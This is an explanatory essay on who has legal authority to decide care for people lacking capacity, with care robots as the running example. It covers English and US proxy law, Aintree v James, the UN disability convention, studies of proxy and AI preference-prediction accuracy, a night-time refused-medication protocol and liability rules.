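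## Who has the authority to decide

The daughter of the woman with dementia may be a better source on her mother than any survey, but that does not give her legal power over her mother's care. Others who may claim a say are a nurse, a judge, the care home that owns the robot, an operator watching through its camera, and the company that wrote its software. Some of them have authority but cannot use it within seconds. The company can shape every movement the robot makes but has no authority over the woman.

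### The person receiving care

A capable adult can refuse care, and nobody else on that list can overrule the refusal. However, a patient cannot order a doctor to provide a treatment. The shoulder patient may end the stretching but cannot make the physiotherapist prescribe more.

People may need help to use this authority. Under the Delaware Code, adults have capacity if they can understand and communicate a decision with support, including technological assistance. A stroke patient who answers by pointing at pictures on a robot's screen can therefore still have capacity. The danger is that whoever provides the help may also steer the answer.

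In England, a person can also refuse a treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and fits the situation, it binds carers and proxies after the person loses capacity. But under the Mental Capacity Act's code of practice, an advance decision cannot refuse basic care such as keeping someone clean, so the woman could not have used one to rule out all washing.

### An English proxy, and why her consent does not settle the use of force

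In England and Wales, people can appoint a proxy by signing a lasting power of attorney while they have capacity and then registering it. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an attorney for personal welfare must be an individual adult, so neither a care company nor an AI can be one. The attorney also cannot appoint a substitute, so they cannot hand the role to an AI.

The attorney's power over welfare begins only when the person lacks capacity for the decision in question, or the attorney reasonably believes so. The daughter might decide about a medicine while her mother still chooses her own clothes. She must act in her mother's best interests and within any restrictions in the document, and she can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. If her brother is also an attorney and the document does not specify how they should act, they must agree by default, so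 a robot that phones the daughter would also need her brother's agreement.

Relatives have conflicts of interest too. The daughter may be exhausted, paying for the care, and expecting to inherit. The Court of Protection, which handles disputes about people who may lack capacity, can direct her decisions, as *Powers of court in relation to operation of lasting powers of attorney* sets out.

Suppose the daughter is the only attorney and agrees by phone that the robot should wash her mother. Her agreement can stand in for the consent her mother cannot give, but it does not entitle the robot to hold her mother's wrist. Under the Act, an attorney who authorises someone else to use force counts as using restraint, so the force must meet the same test of necessity and proportionality that applies to carers.

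Force needs a separate test because it changes what the daughter is deciding. A wash her mother accepts may mean a few uncomfortable minutes, but holding her wrists to wash her may bruise her and leave her afraid of the bathroom for weeks. Whether that is worth it depends partly on how hard her mother is struggling now, which the daughter may be unable to tell over the phone.

### Health care proxies in the United States

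American states have their own rules, and New York's give more weight to the patient's protest than the English rule does. Under the New York State Senate's *Determination of lack of capacity to make health care decisions*, the proxy (called an "agent") has no power until the practitioner in charge of the patient's care finds in writing that the patient lacks capacity. The practitioner must confirm this finding before following the agent's later decisions, and the agent's power stops if the patient regains capacity. This process is slower than the English one but would suit a robot better, because the robot could look for a dated finding but has no good way to check whether a daughter's belief is reasonable.

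If a New York patient objects to a finding of incapacity or to an agent's decision, the objection prevails unless a court finds that the patient lacks capacity. Under this rule, the woman's refusal would override her daughter's consent until a judge ruled, if the wash counts as health care. Waiting for a ruling could delay urgent treatment, since a confused patient may need an antibiotic that night.

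Relatives, close friends and health care providers can take a dispute about a health care agent to court (Public.Law, *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2992*). The court can override a decision the agent made in bad faith (FindLaw, *New York Consolidated Laws, Public Health Law*).

In Delaware, a person can object to a finding of incapacity orally, in writing or by any other act that makes the objection clear. Staff must then treat the person as having capacity unless the person withdraws the objection, a court finds otherwise, a second independent examiner confirms the finding, or a decision is needed urgently to avoid imminent death or serious harm. But the objection has to be to the finding, and it is unclear whether a woman who objects to being washed by pushing the sponge away has done enough.

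Vermont lets an agent authorise care over the patient's objection, but only if the patient signed a special clause beforehand. According to the text on the legal site CounselStack, the agent must accept this responsibility in writing and a clinician must affirm that the patient appeared to understand it. An independent person, such as a lawyer or ombudsman, must also confirm that someone explained the clause to the patient. A daughter named as proxy only on a standard form would not have this power.

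### Clinicians and care workers

Much everyday care for people without capacity involves neither an attorney nor a court. English care workers do not need to be formally appointed, because the Mental Capacity Act protects them when they reasonably believe that care is in the person's best interests. But if the daughter, as attorney, has validly refused the robot's wash, care workers cannot rely on their own view to override her. They may still give life-sustaining treatment, or do what is needed to prevent a serious deterioration, while somebody asks a court to decide.

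Clinicians have a conflict of interest because the same doctor may recommend a treatment, assess whether the patient is able to refuse it, and take the blame if a refusal ends badly. Delaware's second examiner is a partial remedy. New York deals with a related problem by barring a clinician who is the patient's agent from assessing the patient's capacity.

Care workers also need authority over the machine. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) quotes a caregiver in Suzhou, China, whose nursing home had tried a toileting robot. Residents had to lie still in a set position, and the robot rubbed their skin. The staff ended up doing the job themselves. A night carer who sees a robot rubbing a resident's skin should be able to switch it off without a manager's permission.

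### The Court of Protection and *Aintree v James*

The leading English case on deciding for someone else is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James, a professional musician in his late sixties, went into hospital in May 2012, caught an infection and became dependent on a ventilator. After he deteriorated in July, staff considered him unable to decide about his treatment. He still kissed his wife, turned the pages of a newspaper and seemed to enjoy videos on his son's phone.

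The hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that doctors could withhold three treatments if the patient got worse: strong drugs for low blood pressure, a machine to replace his kidney function, and resuscitation. His doctors unanimously supported the request, but his family thought he would want to keep fighting. An independent specialist initially wrote that even his existing treatment was inappropriate because he would never function as a musician again, but later withdrew this opinion.

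The trial judge refused the declaration in early December. James then became much worse, and the Court of Appeal granted the declaration on 21 December, ten days before he died. The Supreme Court accepted that result because of his decline, but it preferred the trial judge's reasoning. Two of the appeal judges had put James's medical interests ahead of his wishes, and the third had asked what a reasonable patient would want. Lady Hale, writing for all five Supreme Court judges, held that the best-interests test considers matters from the patient's point of view. James's wishes therefore carried weight, though they did not automatically prevail, and recovery could mean returning to a life that he himself would find worthwhile.

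She also held that the basic question is whether giving a treatment is lawful, since doctors need a justification for invading someone's body and not for leaving it alone. By that reasoning, anyone who wants to keep washing the woman in the bath has to show that continuing is good for her, while stopping needs no such proof.

The court has no greater powers than the patient would have with full capacity. It could refuse the robot's wash on the woman's behalf, but could not use this power to order doctors to provide a treatment they think wrong for her. Judges have fewer conflicts of interest than anyone else involved, but someone has to bring them the dispute. James's hospital applied in September and waited until December for a hearing. Judges can act overnight in an emergency, as they did over MB's caesarean, but a court is better suited to a refusal that recurs every evening than to a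 single one.

### The owner, the remote operator and the manufacturer

A care home that owns a robot may decide when to offer it, when to take it away and how many staff to have on duty, but owning the robot gives the home no authority over a resident's body. The home also saves money when the robot finishes a job without help. Delaware bars the owners, staff and contractors of a nursing home from acting as agent for a resident who lacks capacity, unless they are close family. The English rules on who may be an attorney contain no such bar, but the same reasoning applies. A manager who benefits when the robot completes a wash should not be the person who consents to it for the resident.

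Once a remote operator answers a call, they can watch through the robot's cameras, talk to the person, steer or stop the robot, and send help. An operator who moves the arm that washes the person is giving care, so under English law they would probably have to make the same checks as a carer in the room. Those checks are hard to make through a camera, on someone the operator met a minute ago. The operator may also have targets for call length, or work for the manufacturer.

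The manufacturer chooses defaults such as how often the robot repeats a reminder, how hard it may grip and whom it calls. Developers' rules for how AI models behave are also defaults. A company makes these choices long before the person refuses anything, and without knowing them. None of these choices is consent on anyone's behalf. The company gains when its robots finish their tasks. It may also gain if a robot calls a human at the slightest doubt, because responsibility then passes to whoever answers.

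Manufacturers are well placed to set limits that nobody can loosen, such as a maximum force and a ban on hiding medicine. Within those limits, the robot should follow the person's decision or the care plan. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, but only named people should be able to authorise care over an objection, and only as far as the law allows.

### The challenge from the UN disability convention

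English and American law both let someone else decide for a person who is found unable to. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges this approach. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning that the law must treat them as holders of rights and recognise their decisions. It also requires states to give them the support they need to exercise that capacity.

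The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this strictly in its General Comment No. 1 of 2014. It said that states should not remove someone's legal capacity because the person decides poorly, and that they should replace substitute decision-making with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, decisions should be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

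For the woman in the bath, a supporter would try to work out what she means by pushing the sponge away. Her daughter might know that she has always hated strangers seeing her undressed, and the best interpretation might be that she wants to be clean but wants this machine to leave. Good carers already do much of this. The two approaches give different answers if she plainly doesn't want anybody to wash her and her skin is breaking down. The best-interests approach may then allow carers to hold her hands briefly, which is very hard to reconcile with the committee's position.

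Critics reply that some people's will is unclear or self-destructive. Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the General Comment could deprive people of treatment and so undermine their rights to health and life. A man with severe depression may refuse food because he believes he deserves to die, and following his stated will could let the illness kill him. If a person gives almost no signals, a supporter who interprets those signals may really be making the decision, without the checks that apply to a proxy.

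The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed separating a person's will, meaning their lasting values and commitments, from their present preferences, and giving priority to the will when the two conflict. This would help with the depressed man, whose refusal goes against the values he held before he became ill. It helps less with dementia, because it would put the woman's old strictness about cleanliness above her present fear, and Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether to do that.

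Defenders of the committee can point out that professionals have long overridden harmless choices in the name of a person's best interests, and that if supporters go unchecked, the remedy is to oversee them. The convention also calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. The demand for support is persuasive, and carers can meet most of it under existing law. A complete ban on substitute decisions is much harder to accept, because carers would have no good way to respond when someone cannot understand a serious and immediate danger.

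The committee's interpretation of the convention does not bind national courts. Britain has ratified the convention but has not made it part of domestic law, the United States has signed but not ratified it, and Canada reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making.

### How well proxies predict what people want

Proxies have to know something about what the person would choose, whether they use substituted judgment, best interests or the best interpretation. Researchers test this by separately asking patients and their proxies about the same imagined situation and comparing the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of people. Proxies correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making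 is inadequate*. Proxies chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes made no significant difference.

Talking with patients about their preferences may mainly make proxies less likely to admit that they don't know them, according to research cited in *I Wish I Knew*. But findings vary. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that proxies predicted patients' preferences with a median accuracy of 71% across studies, and in one small study, proxies who had discussed those preferences with the patient predicted them better.

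Even these percentages can overstate how well proxies know what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and proxies considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Proxies were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a proxy who knew nothing about the patient and always answered "yes" would have been right slightly more often.

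More than 90% of the situations in the large review involved life-sustaining treatment. A daughter who has watched her mother's habits for 50 years may predict her wishes about washing much better than her wishes about a ventilator. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which even the care orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. People's preferences also change, and for about 30% of people they change unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

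### Asking an AI what the person would have wanted

Some ethicists want to supplement human proxies with software. An early proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use surveys to estimate what people of a similar age and background want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on one person's emails, health records and questionnaire answers to predict which treatment the person would choose, how far they would want their family involved, and how certain they would be. They argue that this respects autonomy better than statistics about strangers, and that the model would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than human proxies.

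Starke and colleagues tested a simpler kind of predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6%, higher than that of the participants' own partners. This is only slightly above the 68% in the older review, and the two figures come from different questions.

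In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure from a much smaller test. Fifteen people aged 40 and over trained an AI agent to act as their proxy, then considered five situations involving resuscitation. They agreed with the agent in about 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). But they had described their preferences to it during the same session, and repeating someone's views minutes later is far easier than predicting them years later, after an illness has changed the person's life. Six of the 15 could not name a person they would trust as proxy, so such a tool might matter most to people with no human alternative. Some participants wanted a human to approve the agent's decisions.

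*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that a prediction of someone's preferences is reconstructed from patterns and differs in kind from a choice the person has considered and authorised. A model can also reproduce unfairness in its training data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those records could treat a group's distrust of hospitals as evidence that an individual wants treatment.

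In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as proxies supported the idea of predicting patients' preferences. They wanted to control how the predictions were used, and some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer that human proxies are also fallible and that the model should inform people, not replace them. They had not yet finished or formally tested their own prototype. They also discuss other ethicists' suggestion that the software draft an advance directive, which the person corrects and approves while still capable of deciding. This is the most convincing use because the person makes the final decision.

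A model trained on the woman's old emails to predict her wishes would be little help in deciding whether to wash her, because the emails would contain nothing about her fear of the sponge. Neither her daughter's consent nor even a correct prediction that she would have wanted the wash authorises anyone to hold her down.

### One refused tablet at night

Suppose the woman with dementia still lives in her own home, and her daughter, who alone holds power of attorney for her, lives an hour away. At ten each night a robot hands the woman a tablet for epilepsy. Her doctor's written plan allows the dose to be up to four hours late and includes a version that dissolves in water. One night the woman turns her head away and says no.

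| Time | What the robot does | What people can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Puts the tablet away and asks whether anything is wrong | She can refuse without passing a test of capacity first |
| 22:40 | Tells her what the medicine is for and offers the dissolved version once | She can accept it or refuse again |
| 22:45 | Calls the care company's night operator | The operator can talk to her, look for signs of illness and send a carer |
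| 23:00 | Calls her daughter | The daughter can agree to a different form or time, or ask for a visit |
| 23:15 | Calls the on-call nurse or doctor | The clinician can judge how dangerous a missed dose is and what to do about it |
| 02:00 | Records the dose as missed, lets her sleep and watches for a seizure | Nobody has authorised anything more |

The robot may do the first two steps alone. It may not stir the medicine into her cocoa, pretend that her daughter has just rung or hold her chin. If she has a seizure, it skips the rest of the list and calls an ambulance, as her plan directs.

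The robot also needs to know when to stop waiting for a proxy. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2024), a proxy is reasonably available only if others can contact them without undue effort and they can act as quickly as the situation requires. A daughter who is asleep with her phone off does not meet that test, so the robot moves on to the nurse.

If nobody answers, the robot gains no new authority. Otherwise a company could expand what its robots may do to people by leaving its phones unstaffed. If the operator, the daughter and the clinician each answer 80% of the time, independently, all three fail to answer 0.8% of the time, or about once every two and a half years with one refusal a week. If the home's internet connection also fails on one night in a hundred, the figure rises to about 1.8%. The robot therefore needs a second way to call out, and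 the doctor has to decide in advance what should happen if every call fails. For a drug that she cannot safely miss, the plan should have a person there at ten o'clock.

The log should record what the woman said and did, the robot's exact words, the time and result of each call, and the reasons people gave for their decisions. It should also show which versions of the plan and the software the robot was using. Entries should describe what happened, such as "turned her head and said no", rather than label her "non-compliant". Neither the care company nor the manufacturer should be able to alter the log. A nurse should read it in the morning and ask the doctor to review the medicine if the woman keeps refusing.

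Liability depends on what went wrong. A robot cannot be sued, and it cannot hold the reasonable belief that protects a human carer under English law. If the operator made the robot force the tablet into her mouth, she may have a claim for battery against the operator, and the operator's employer may have to pay. If she was injured because one operator was covering several hundred homes, the care company may be liable for negligence, which the Mental Capacity Act does not excuse. A doctor who carelessly set an unsafe time limit could also be liable.

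The manufacturer may be liable if faulty software caused the injury, for instance by recording calls that it never made. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker of a defective product was careless, though it is unclear how far the Act covers software sold on its own. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

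These product rules compensate people for injury. If the software forced a tablet on her without any person telling it to, and she was unharmed, she would have little to claim under them. A battery claim would also be uncertain, because battery normally requires that a person intended the contact.

She may also have a seizure even though the robot, her daughter and the staff all did their jobs properly. In that case, perhaps nobody is liable. If courts or regulators treated every missed dose as the company's fault, the company would have a strong reason to build a robot that does not accept refusals.
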